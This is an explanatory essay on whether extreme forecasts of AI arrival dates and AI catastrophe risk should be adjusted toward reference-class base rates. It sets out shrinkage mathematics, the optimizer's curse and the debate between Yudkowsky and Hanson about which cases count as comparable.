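# Should Extreme AI Timeline and Risk Estimates Be Shrunk Toward Reference Classes?

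## What shrinking a forecast means, and which AI estimates are in dispute

Shrinking a forecast means moving it part of the way toward what usually happened in comparable cases. For example, someone who expects a project to finish unusually fast might predict a later date after learning how long similar projects usually take. People disagree about whether to shrink forecasts about artificial intelligence in the same way, partly because the published forecasts differ so widely.

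Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predicted in November that AI able to replace all the human researchers at an AI company would probably arrive in 2027. They write for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of human extinction within three years at 70%, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. The skeptics in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) gave AI a 0.12% chance of causing an existential catastrophe (extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) by 2100. Depending on which of these risk estimates they believed, a reader might want to drop almost everything else or change no plans at all.

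### How shrinkage works

A homeowner asks a builder how long an extension will take. The builder considers the foundations, the roof and the plumber's availability, and answers 10 months. That answer is a *raw forecast*, an estimate before any correction toward a base rate. The builder took the *inside view*, which means forecasting from the details and causes of the particular case.

The homeowner could also put the plans aside and find out how long similar extensions took. Suppose they averaged 30 months. Those past jobs are a *reference class*, a set of past cases that someone treats as comparable to the current one. Forecasting from their record is the *outside view*. For a yes-or-no question, the forecaster would use the *base rate*, or how often the outcome occurred in the reference class. If 5 of 50 similar jobs had finished within 10 months, the base rate for finishing that fast would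 be 10%.

*Shrinkage* puts the raw forecast and the record together:

shrunk estimate = class average + w × (raw estimate − class average)

Here w is a weight between 0 and 1. With w = 0.4, the homeowner gets 30 + 0.4 × (10 − 30) = 22 months. At w = 1 the homeowner would plan for the builder's 10 months, and at w = 0 for the class average of 30. When the forecast is a probability, the base rate replaces the class average.

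The weight w should roughly reflect how much the builder knows about this job beyond what the record of similar jobs shows. It should be high if the builder's past estimates distinguished quick jobs from slow ones, and close to zero if they bore no relation to how long the jobs took. The homeowner also has to choose the reference class, because all extensions in the country, all extensions by this builder and all extensions begun in winter would probably have different averages. The formula doesn't determine w or the reference class, and much of the argument about AI is over these two choices.

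Shrinking a forecast can also make it more optimistic. If the builder had said 50 months, the same weight would have shortened the forecast to 38.

### When advanced AI will arrive

In discussions of AI, a *timeline* is a probability distribution over the date at which a stated level of AI arrives. Forecasters often report only the median, the date by which they think arrival is as likely as not, which leaves out how widely their estimates are spread. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* when an "Automated Coder" would arrive, meaning an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, with a 10% chance of arrival after April 2030. Eli Lifland's median was January 2030, with a 10% chance of arrival after October 2070.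 Lifland's long tail already allows for the possibility that the problem is far harder than it looks, which is much of what a skeptic would want from the outside view, so correcting both medians by the same rule would overlook an adjustment he has already made.

The group's November update concerns a further milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. A company has roughly reached it when it would rather have only automated researchers than the best human researchers in the world without any AI. All the authors thought this was likely to happen in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and so able to automate all white-collar work.

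These dates moved quickly. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish author, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%. The biggest reason for the change was a report by METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities. Lifland and colleagues inferred from it that AI was already speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. One can read the surprise as strong evidence of acceleration, or as a reason to trust the model's next output a little less, since the model had just missed badly. But several simpler extrapolations also gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, so the result doesn't depend on the model alone.

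Some people who broadly accepted the new evidence did not go as far as the group did in its conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time*, and worried that others were overreacting. Mowshowitz also pointed out that people use "timelines" for different endpoints, from the development of a system with particular abilities to the moment when human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

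AI researchers as a profession have given much later dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the field for the research organization RAND. The most recent large survey available for the review, conducted by AI Impacts in 2023, gave a median date of 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence". AI Impacts defines this as AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The respondents' combined forecast also gave a 10% chance of arrival by 2027, so as a group they considered a date that early unlikely but possible.

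It would be unwise to rely on the exact year. The same survey had a median of 2116 for "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. That is 69 years later than the 2047 median, although the two milestones are nearly the same by definition, since an occupation is more or less a set of tasks. Sarma and colleagues add that the framing of a question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays fixed. The 2047 median was also 13 years earlier than the one from a survey a year before. It may no longer describe what the profession thinks, since researchers have answered a newer survey, in which more than half favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development, according to Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*.

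The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives more recent dates. In April and May 2026, the institute surveyed its standing panel of AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with top records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-range questions. It asked about *artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, which usually means AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. The survey defined AGI more strictly, as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was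 2047.

The assumption matters. Multiplying the experts' median answers together gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and about 40% by 2050, and the chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. These figures are rough, because multiplying the medians of separate questions need not give the median for the combined question. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project gave a very similar milestone a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, and differences of definition can hardly explain a gap that wide. Timing may explain some of it, because the panel answered about half a year before the METR report came out. The choice of forecasters matters as well. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in a 2025 forecasting survey had a median of 2030 for AI better than humans at every cognitive task.

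### How likely a catastrophe is

A *catastrophe probability* is the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster by a stated date. It is informally called p(doom). In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) described the term as suddenly mainstream and joked that people just make the number up. Many of the figures in circulation lack a date, and "comparable disaster" covers events of very different sizes.

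The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as AI directly killing more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The institute's panel gave its forecasts in May and June 2026. In September the institute asked four leading AI models a similar question and published the median of their answers in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

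| Probability of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Median expert, if AI progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Median expert, if AI progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

Slow progress here means that AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and rapid progress means it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The experts' estimate of the risk by 2100 is five times as high in the rapid case, so part of the disagreement about catastrophe is about timelines. Someone who moves an early timeline later, lowers the risk estimate to match, and then also shrinks that estimate toward a reference class may be correcting the same error twice.

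Superforecasters have tended to give lower risks of the very worst outcomes than AI specialists do, as the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also found. The 0.12% figure comes from a group consisting mainly of superforecasters. That exercise brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to work out what divided them, and the "concerned" participants, all experts in the field, gave 20% for the same event by the same date. Forecasters disagree about whether AI will go beyond a serious accident and cause a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity or ends it, but the low number doesn't reflect a general belief that AI is harmless. On the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, compared with 62% for the median expert.

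The 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 respondents. The mean is more than three times the median, which suggests that a minority gave very high numbers. The question had no deadline, so the answers are hard to compare with the panel's. Audience members answered a slightly altered version before a public event on the subject at Harvard, and their mean was 50.5%, but people who attend such an event are not a random sample. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports an estimate of 10% across 241 language models that were given the researchers' question.

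Well-known individuals mostly give higher figures, though for different outcomes and time frames. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), gave more than 10% for extinction within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% without naming a date. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* lists both estimates alongside Williams's 70%. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton gives 50% for extinction from losing control of superhuman AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that in 2023 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gave 20% for an outcome that "turns out catastrophic".

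The event being forecast can easily shift between estimates, even when they come from the same person. In an interview quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the risk of things going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilization as a whole at 10–25%, including through wrongdoing by people and states as well as faults in the AI. The Forecasting Research Institute presented a later figure of his as a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades. Extinction is a much narrower event, so a reference class that suits one estimate may be useless for the other.

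### Extreme in which direction?

Low risk estimates and late arrival dates can be extreme too. A 0.12% risk that AI will cause an existential catastrophe this century means 99.88% confidence that it will not, and an arrival date in the 2110s is far from most other published medians.

Suppose, for illustration, that comparable disasters had a base rate of 3%, and let w be 0.4 again. The concerned experts' 20% would fall to 9.8%, and the skeptics' 0.12% would rise to about 1.8%. The skeptics' figure would increase fifteenfold, but the experts' would move much further in percentage points, so the size of a correction depends partly on the scale. Shrinkage would also move arrival dates toward the reference class. If the technologies in that class typically took 30 years to arrive, a 2027 median would move later and a 2116 median would move earlier.

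How shrinkage changes a forecast depends on the base rate. Humanity has never gone extinct, so if the reference class is past centuries of human history, the base rate is zero and shrinkage would lower even an estimate of 0.12%. An estimate is extreme only relative to a reference class, so people who disagree about the class will disagree about which forecasts need correcting.

Some people would shrink the published estimates toward the base rate, whether they are above or below it, because they think a forecast far from the historical record more often reflects error than insight. Others would follow the specific evidence because they think the measurements and mechanisms of AI progress are more informative than any collection of loosely similar cases. A third group would give no number because they think neither the raw forecast nor the base rate has enough support to justify a probability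 for an unprecedented event.

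## The case for shrinking: noisy judgement and selected numbers

People who want to shrink extreme AI estimates make two separate arguments. The first is that forecasts contain error, and an extreme forecast is more likely than a moderate one to contain a large error in the direction of the extreme. The second is that readers see an unrepresentative sample of forecasts, because striking ones attract more attention. Both arguments would apply even if every forecaster were honest and competent and had no general bias toward optimism or pessimism.

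### Correcting an intuitive estimate

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), a report for the US military's research agency, sets out a five-step procedure for shrinking an expert's estimate. Its example is a publisher who likes a manuscript and wants to know how many copies it will sell.

1. The publisher chooses a reference class. Books by the same author are the most natural comparison, but the new book could easily fall outside their range. The class of all hardcover novels offers plenty of data but lumps together very different books. Books on the same topic may be the best compromise.
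2. The publisher finds out how sales vary within that class. Suppose the average is 4,000 copies.
3. The publisher makes an intuitive estimate from the manuscript itself, say 12,000 copies.
4. The publisher judges how well such estimates predict sales. With good records, this is the correlation between past estimates and actual sales, which is 0 if the estimates were useless and 1 if they were perfect. Without records, the publisher can ask how often they would correctly pick the better seller of two manuscripts. If the answer is 80%, doubling it and subtracting 1 gives 0.6, a rough substitute for the correlation.
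5. The publisher keeps that fraction of the distance from the class average: 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

The correction is necessary because people tend to match their predictions to their impressions. An editor who finds a manuscript more impressive than 95% of its rivals will probably predict sales in the top 5%, which would make sense only if impressions predicted sales perfectly. To check, Kahneman and Tversky suggested asking the editor what share of manuscripts would have made a stronger impression, and what share of books sell more than the predicted number. If the two shares are about equal, the editor has made no allowance for uncertainty. Similar questions would be worth asking AI forecasters, because shrinking a forecast they have already moderated would count the base rate twice.

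The procedure also applies to the range around an estimate. In the studies Kahneman and Tversky reviewed, people gave ranges they were 98% sure contained the right answer, and the answer typically fell outside more than 25% of the time. Weather forecasters did far better when predicting the next day's temperature, probably because they see similar conditions repeatedly and soon learn what happened. AGI forecasters get no such feedback, so there is reason to distrust a narrow range of dates as well as an early median.

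An expert who follows these steps will almost never predict something more extreme than anything in the reference class. This seems like a serious flaw for forecasting AI, which might be such an exception. Kahneman and Tversky replied that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptions only by wrongly labeling many ordinary cases as exceptional. That is a good answer for a publisher with hundreds of manuscripts, but less reassuring when missing a single exception would be disastrous. Even then, it is probably better to prepare for an unlikely event than to pretend it is likely.

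Kahneman and Tversky had not evaluated the procedure systematically, and they thought that some problems were "essentially unique", with little or no relevant record to draw on. One of their examples was predicting when someone would find an effective cure for leukemia, which looks similar to predicting when AGI will arrive. Rewording the question sometimes makes a comparison possible. For example, development projects in different technologies may have very different total costs, but one can still compare how far each went over budget.

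### How much weight a noisy estimate deserves

The weight w has a simple formula under some assumptions. Suppose the true values in a reference class have variance τ². (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation.) Suppose also that a forecaster's estimate equals the true value plus an error, and that the errors average zero, have variance σ² and are unrelated to the true value.

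Estimates then differ from one another for two reasons, so their variance is τ² + σ². The best straight-line prediction of the truth from the estimate has a slope equal to the covariance of the two, divided by the variance of the estimates. Only the true value contributes to the covariance, which is therefore τ². This gives:

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If the true values and the errors both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The reference class supplies the *prior*, which is what one should believe before seeing the estimate, and the shrunk estimate is the mean of that belief after updating on the estimate.

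When σ is small, most of the variation among estimates reflects real differences. As σ grows, more of an estimate's distance from the average is likely to be luck, so w falls. If the errors have the same standard deviation as the true values, w is 0.5. If the errors' standard deviation is twice as large, w is 0.2, and if it is ten times as large, w is about 0.01.

Kahneman and Tversky multiplied by the correlation, which is the square root of w in this model. The two rules are consistent because they start from different raw forecasts. The publisher in Kahneman and Tversky's example makes predictions that vary as much as actual sales. In the Bayesian model, errors make the raw estimates vary more than the true values, so the estimates need a larger correction.

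In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator, used this reasoning to criticize people who chose charities by multiplying together several rough guesses. He granted that such a calculation may be as likely to come out too low as too high, but argued that this isn't enough to justify taking the result at face value. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for him.

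Karnofsky's clearest example was a website that ranks beers. It gave every beer the equivalent of ten extra reviews at the site's average score of 3.66 out of 5. A beer with ten five-star reviews would score 4.33, and one with a hundred would score 4.88. This adjustment is sensible even if the reviewers are unbiased, because ten reviews are only weak evidence that a beer is so much better than most.

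The correction can be far larger than people expect. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone makes a claim of size X whose error also has a standard deviation of X. Then w is 1/(1 + X²), and the shrunk estimate is X/(1 + X²). A claim of 1 shrinks to 0.5, but a claim of 10 shrinks to about 0.1, so the larger claim produces the smaller estimate. Karnofsky therefore objected to people who cut a suspicious figure to 10% or 20% of its original value and thought they were being conservative. The right discount depends on how noisy the estimate is and how far it lies from the prior.

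This result depends on the shape of the prior, as the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in a comment on Karnofsky's post. Ord agreed that estimates should move toward a prior but thought a normal distribution, which gives extreme values almost no chance, was wrong for some of the cases under discussion. If a few members of a class differ enormously from the rest, an extreme estimate is more believable and should shrink less.

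More independent evidence also raises w. If τ and σ are equal, one estimate gets a weight of 0.5, while the average of four independent estimates gets 0.8. If the four estimates' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, the average gets only 0.54. The AI Futures Project found that several simple extrapolations gave similar dates for the superhuman AI researcher. That agreement is reassuring, but probably less so than it looks, because forecasters in this field use many of the same measurements.

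Karnofsky did not think the formula could settle hard cases. He argued that reference classes are debatable and that a formal prior can be less accurate than intuition when it leaves out most of what a person knows. His argument is a good reason to discount rough and extravagant estimates, but it doesn't establish what number to shrink them toward.

### What James and Stein proved

One argument for shrinking requires no prior beliefs. In 1961 the statisticians Willard James and Charles Stein considered measurements of three or more unknown quantities, with independent, normal errors of the same known variance. They proved that shrinking all the measurements toward a fixed point, by an amount calculated from the data, gives a smaller expected total squared error than taking them at face value, whatever the real values are.

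With at least four quantities, one can shrink toward the average of the measurements instead. In Efron's *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, the weight is:

w = 1 − (N − 3)σ² / S

Here N is the number of quantities and S is the sum of the squared distances between the measurements and their average. If the measurements are barely more scattered than error alone would make them, w is close to zero, but if they are much more scattered, w is close to 1 and shrinking hardly moves them.

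Efron tried this on the batting averages of 18 baseball players after their first 45 attempts in the 1970 season. The weight on each player's own average was about 0.21, so every average moved most of the way to the group's. The shrunk averages predicted the rest of the season with 28% of the total squared error of the raw averages.

But the theorem is about total error, and Vassend, Sober and Fitelson stress in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox* that one shouldn't expect shrinkage to improve every individual estimate. Efron ran a simulation with ten quantities, nine between −0.81 and 1.89 and one at 4. Shrinking reduced the total error from 10.12 to 8.13 but nearly doubled the error for the outlier, from 1.08 to 2.04. If AI is an outlier among technologies, a person who shrinks every technology forecast could do well overall but badly on AI, the forecast that matters most.

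One remedy is to limit how far shrinkage can move any single estimate. Roberto Clemente, an exceptional hitter, was batting .400 early in the season. Full shrinkage lowered his estimate to .294, while a capped version lowered it only to .334. He hit .346 over the remaining games. Efron reports that the cap lost only about 10% of shrinkage's overall benefit. A forecaster could likewise shrink an AI estimate but limit how far it moves from strong direct evidence.

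The theorem also doesn't determine which cases belong together. It applies even to unrelated quantities, sometimes with strange results. Vassend and colleagues consider adding the share of foreign cars in Chicago to the list of batting averages. If a sample shows 40% foreign cars, shrinkage pulls the estimate down toward the group average of about 27%. If one counts domestic cars instead, shrinkage pulls the 60% down as well, and the two estimates no longer add up to 100%. Choosing a sensible reference class still requires knowledge of the subject, and AI forecasts also lack a known error variance.

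### The optimizer's curse

Noise is a bigger problem when people select an estimate because it is extreme. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that someone who always chooses the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased.

Suppose ten forecasters estimate the same quantity. Each is right on average, and their errors are independent and normal, with the same standard deviation. The highest forecast will then exceed the truth by about 1.5 standard deviations on average. There must be some overshoot because the highest forecast can never be lower than the first forecaster's, whose errors average zero. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) proves the general case, in which the options have different true values.

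The same arithmetic applies to the earliest of several arrival dates. The last column assumes, for illustration, that each forecaster's error has a standard deviation of eight years.

| Number of forecasters | Average error of the most extreme forecast, in standard deviations | Average error in years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 12 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 16 |

A homeowner who asks ten builders for a completion date and hires the most optimistic one will have this problem. Auction researchers call a closely related effect the winner's curse, in which the firm that wins a contract with the lowest bid has probably underestimated its costs.

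In many decisions, real differences between the options reduce the optimizer's curse. With three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, compared with 0.85 when they are equally good. (The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected after a reader found a simulation error.) This reduction doesn't apply to forecasts of a single date, because they are all estimates of the same quantity.

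Shared errors reduce the effect because they bring the most extreme forecaster closer to the others. If the ten forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average overshoot falls from 1.54 to about 1.1 standard deviations. But the forecasters may all be wrong together, and comparing them with one another won't reveal it.

The curse also favors unreliable estimates. In *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), titotal simulated a choice among 30 charitable projects. Half had good evidence behind them and half were speculative, with errors four times as large, though the speculative projects were no better on average. The project with the highest estimate was speculative 93% of the time, and choosing it was usually a mistake. After titotal applied the Bayesian weights (0.8 for the well-evidenced projects and 0.2 for the speculative ones), a well-evidenced project ranked first 90%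 of the time, and the choice between the two kinds was right about 75% of the time. By the same logic, the noisiest AI forecasts should cluster at both ends of the range.

In the simulation, titotal knew how widely the true values and the errors varied. In practice, people have to guess both, and a bad guess adds more error.

### Which AI estimates reach the public

Extreme AI forecasts make better headlines than moderate ones. In the 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers answered the question about extinction or permanent disempowerment. Their median answer was 5%, but Marcus Williams's 70% is more memorable. Even if all 1,321 had been unbiased forecasters with independent normal errors, the highest answer would have been more than three standard deviations too high on average. Real answers don't fit those assumptions well, so this is only a guide to how strong selection can be.

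Low estimates can be selected too. The adversarial collaboration that produced the skeptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20% brought people together because they disagreed, so neither figure is a random draw from informed opinion.

Ordinary shrinkage doesn't fully correct for this, because it assumes that errors average zero, and the errors in forecasts chosen for being extreme don't. A reader who knows all ten forecasts can average them, but one who has heard only the most extreme would need to estimate roughly how many others there were, correct for the overshoot, and then shrink the corrected forecast.

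Selection can also affect the arguments forecasters rely on. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), Sempere argued that a small, intelligent community had spent years developing the case for AI risk, while no community had put the same effort into the case against it. People who find the idea absurd on first hearing usually move on to something else, so their objections stay undeveloped and the people who remain can easily rebut them.

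One of Sempere's colleagues in the forecasting group Samotsvety compared this with Christian apologetics. There are many more full-time apologists than full-time opponents, so a newcomer who weighs the available arguments may find the religious side stronger than it is. The colleague added that evolution once had the same advantage in resources over creationism, and evolution was right. An imbalance of effort is a reason to put less trust in which side's arguments seem stronger, but it doesn't show which side is wrong.

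Sempere also suspected social pressure. People who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area tended to become more worried about AI, and Sempere thought this had a lot to do with being surrounded by people who treated short timelines and high risk as the rational view. But they may simply have learned more, because they were closer to the companies that build AI. Sempere offers personal impressions, not measurements, so it is hard to say how much each explanation contributes.

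Another worry was that many arguments for catastrophe have many steps. If five independent steps each have an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only 33%. Kahneman and Tversky made a similar point about building projects, which finish on time only if there are no strikes, late deliveries or unusual weather. Others have replied that breaking a risk into a long chain of steps biases the estimate downward, because there may be many routes to disaster. Sempere was inclined to give some weight to both views.

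For similar reasons, Sempere distinguished the probability that a model gives from the probability that someone should assign after allowing for the chance that the model is wrong. Suppose a model gives an 80% risk, there is a 60% chance that the model is roughly right, and the risk is 5% if it isn't. The overall probability is then 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 5% = 50%. This is equivalent to shrinkage with w = 0.6 and the 5% in place of the base rate.

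Sempere's own estimate of the probability of doom was about 10%, far below the 80% by 2070 that had prompted the essay but well above the skeptics' 0.12%. Sempere acknowledged that the essay was largely a reaction to views encountered between 2016 and 2019, which perhaps nobody still held. The field has also changed since 2023, and skeptics of AI risk now have more developed arguments. The general mechanism still seems plausible, since people who think a danger is negligible have little reason to spend a career studying it.

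### The prior against living at a special time

A forecast that AI will transform or destroy civilization within a few years implies that people alive today have an extraordinary place in history. The philosopher William MacAskill thought any claim of this kind should start from a very low probability. He wrote *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019) for effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good. He estimated that those who cared most about the long-run future generally gave this century more than a 10% chance of being the most influential ever, and that many would have given it more than 30%.

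"Influential" here refers to how much good a person can expect to do by spending a given amount of resources directly at a particular time. This affects whether donors should spend now or save. In an example from the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a later version of the argument, $1 growing at 5% a year becomes about $17,000 after 200 years, so spending it today makes sense only if today's opportunities are unusually good.

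MacAskill's first argument is about base rates. If civilization lasts for n centuries and nothing is known about which one matters most, each has a 1 in n chance of being the most important. With 10,000 centuries, the prior for this century is 0.01%. Raising that to 10% would take evidence about 1,100 times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false, and raising it to 30% would take evidence about 4,300 times as likely. MacAskill doubted that the available arguments were anywhere near that strong, given how easily people can go wrong when reasoning about such things.

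His second argument is inductive. People's knowledge and their opportunities to do good have generally grown over time, so past donors would often have done better to leave their money to later generations. If the pattern continues, the most influential people are still to come.

Ord replied that the conclusion depended mostly on the prior, and that spreading the prior evenly over all centuries was a mistake. The events that would make a century pivotal, such as extinction or the permanent entrenchment of one set of values, can prevent later centuries from being pivotal. The prior should therefore favor earlier centuries.

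Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for events that have not yet happened, shows how much this can matter. It assumes that a pivotal event has the same unknown chance of happening in every century, and that every value of that chance is equally plausible at the outset. After n centuries without such an event, the probability for the next century is 1/(n + 2). Counting 100 centuries since the beginnings of agriculture gives about 1%. Raising that to 10% would take evidence only about 11 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Counting the roughly 3,000 centuries of *Homo sapiens* gives about 0.03%, and the evidence would again have to be very strong, more than 300 times as likely if the claim is true.

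It is therefore hard to say how low the prior should be. *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?* notes that MacAskill's paper gives no figures for either the prior or the final probability, which makes it hard to tell how large the disagreement is in practice. The argument also applies more directly to catastrophe than to timelines. AGI could arrive in 2030 without making this the most influential century, if people adapted to it as they did to electricity or if later decisions mattered more.

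## The case against shrinking: specific evidence and steady trends

People who oppose shrinking AI forecasts object to what others put into the formula, but rarely dispute the formula itself. They argue that it is too easy to pick a reference class that gives the answer one wants, and that many forecasts already include the correction skeptics want to add.

### Choosing a class to suit the conclusion

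Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superhuman AI, made the best-known version of this objection in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010). He began with experiments in which the outside view clearly predicts better. People who made detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while those who didn't expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, on average. Japanese students expected to complete their essays ten days early but completed them one day early, as they said they had done with similar work in the past.

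Yudkowsky thought it reasonable to ask what happened last time and ignore everything else in such cases. The new essay differs from the old ones no more than they differ from one another, and the same habits produce them all. He compared this to drawing another ball from a barrel after seeing many drawn.

Self-improving AI is harder to assign to a reference class. A blogger called taw grouped belief in it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly never come true. That class suggests that nothing much will happen. The economist Robin Hanson grouped self-improving AI with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which began a period of much faster growth. That suggests the whole world economy will accelerate. Yudkowsky would have grouped it with the origin of life and the beginning of human design, which suggests that one AI project will abruptly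 leave everyone else behind. He called this kind of dispute "reference class tennis". Everyone will know afterward which comparison was right, but that doesn't help forecasters choose one now.

Hanson's class also leaves people a lot of choice even after they agree on the cases. In his figures, the doubling time fell from 34 million years for animal brain size to 230,000 years for the hunter population, 860 years for farmers and about 15 years for the modern economy. Those are speed-ups of roughly 150, 270 and 60 times. Hanson extrapolated to a doubling time of one to two weeks, but dividing 15 years by each of the three factors gives a range from three weeks to three months.

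Hanson replied that he had never tried to end the discussion. He saw inside and outside views as ends of a continuum, with outside views using easily observed features that have proved useful in many settings, and inside views using more theoretical concepts and longer chains of inference. He thought what mattered was how well grounded the concepts were, so he asked Yudkowsky to look at how others had fared when they relied on ideas like "intelligence" and "self-improving". In an earlier exchange on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson had complained that Yudkowsky answered him with a parable in which Plato insists that outside views always win, a stronger claim than Hanson's own.

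The request for a track record was fair. Yudkowsky preferred to reason about causes and make only weak, vague predictions, but he gave no evidence that this works better than a loose comparison. His early forecasts don't help his case. In 1999 he called 2020 the most realistic date for an AI that improves itself far beyond human level, and he expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that he made dramatic and seemingly overconfident predictions at every stage of his career.

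Yudkowsky's standard for a genuine outside view is still useful. In a 2005 mailing-list message, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, he wrote that a forecaster should be able to look up what happened "the last dozen times someone tried pretty much the same thing." Otherwise the forecaster has to decide which cases are relevant, and will probably remember the successes or failures that support the conclusion they favor. This is a good reason to distrust a single convenient reference class, but a weaker objection to a forecaster who lists several classes and admits that they disagree. People can also pick causal arguments to suit a conclusion.

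### Which way doubt should move a date

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote a report on AI timelines known as Bio Anchors. She estimated how much computation it might take to train a human-level AI, using comparisons with the human brain and with evolution, and then projected when someone could afford that much. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the report gave a 10% chance of "transformative AI" by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

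Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is an imaginary dialogue about this report and its predecessors. A character called Humbali insists that anyone unsure of a shorter timeline should move it toward the report's median, because that is the base rate. Yudkowsky answers that the median isn't a base rate, because people building AI and evolution producing a brain are too dissimilar. He adds that the brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect AGI to arrive as soon as computers could draw 20 watts.

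He thought the date depended on the available computing power, researchers' knowledge, and how much computing power AGI would need given that knowledge. Only the first was easy to project. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that supercomputers would match his estimate of the brain's computing power by about 2010. They did so in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

Humbali also argues that doubt should spread a forecast over more years and so make its median later. Yudkowsky's counterexample is a forecast with a median 50,000 years away. It is spread extremely thinly but implies only about a 1% chance of AGI in the next thousand years, which is a very confident claim. Moving a forecast later therefore requires a reason to think it is too early, and uncertainty about the date isn't enough. The optimizer's curse is such a reason when someone has picked the earliest of many forecasts,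 but it doesn't apply to every early forecast.

Events since then have mostly favored the shorter timelines. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) judges the report's main prediction to be about 20 years too late. Cotra expected effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. A trillionfold increase would take about 22 years at the first rate and 12 at the second.

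Most of the error came from Cotra's assumption that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, when the real figure was about 200%. She had relied mainly on a study of image classifiers whose results imply about 68% a year, then lowered the rate because progress on harder goals might be slower. Her caution made the forecast worse, though 68% would also have been much too low. A later version of the model with updated inputs gives AGI in about 2030. AGI hasn't arrived, so nobody can score these dates yet, but anyone who in 2021 shrank an early timeline toward 2052 probably moved it the wrong way.

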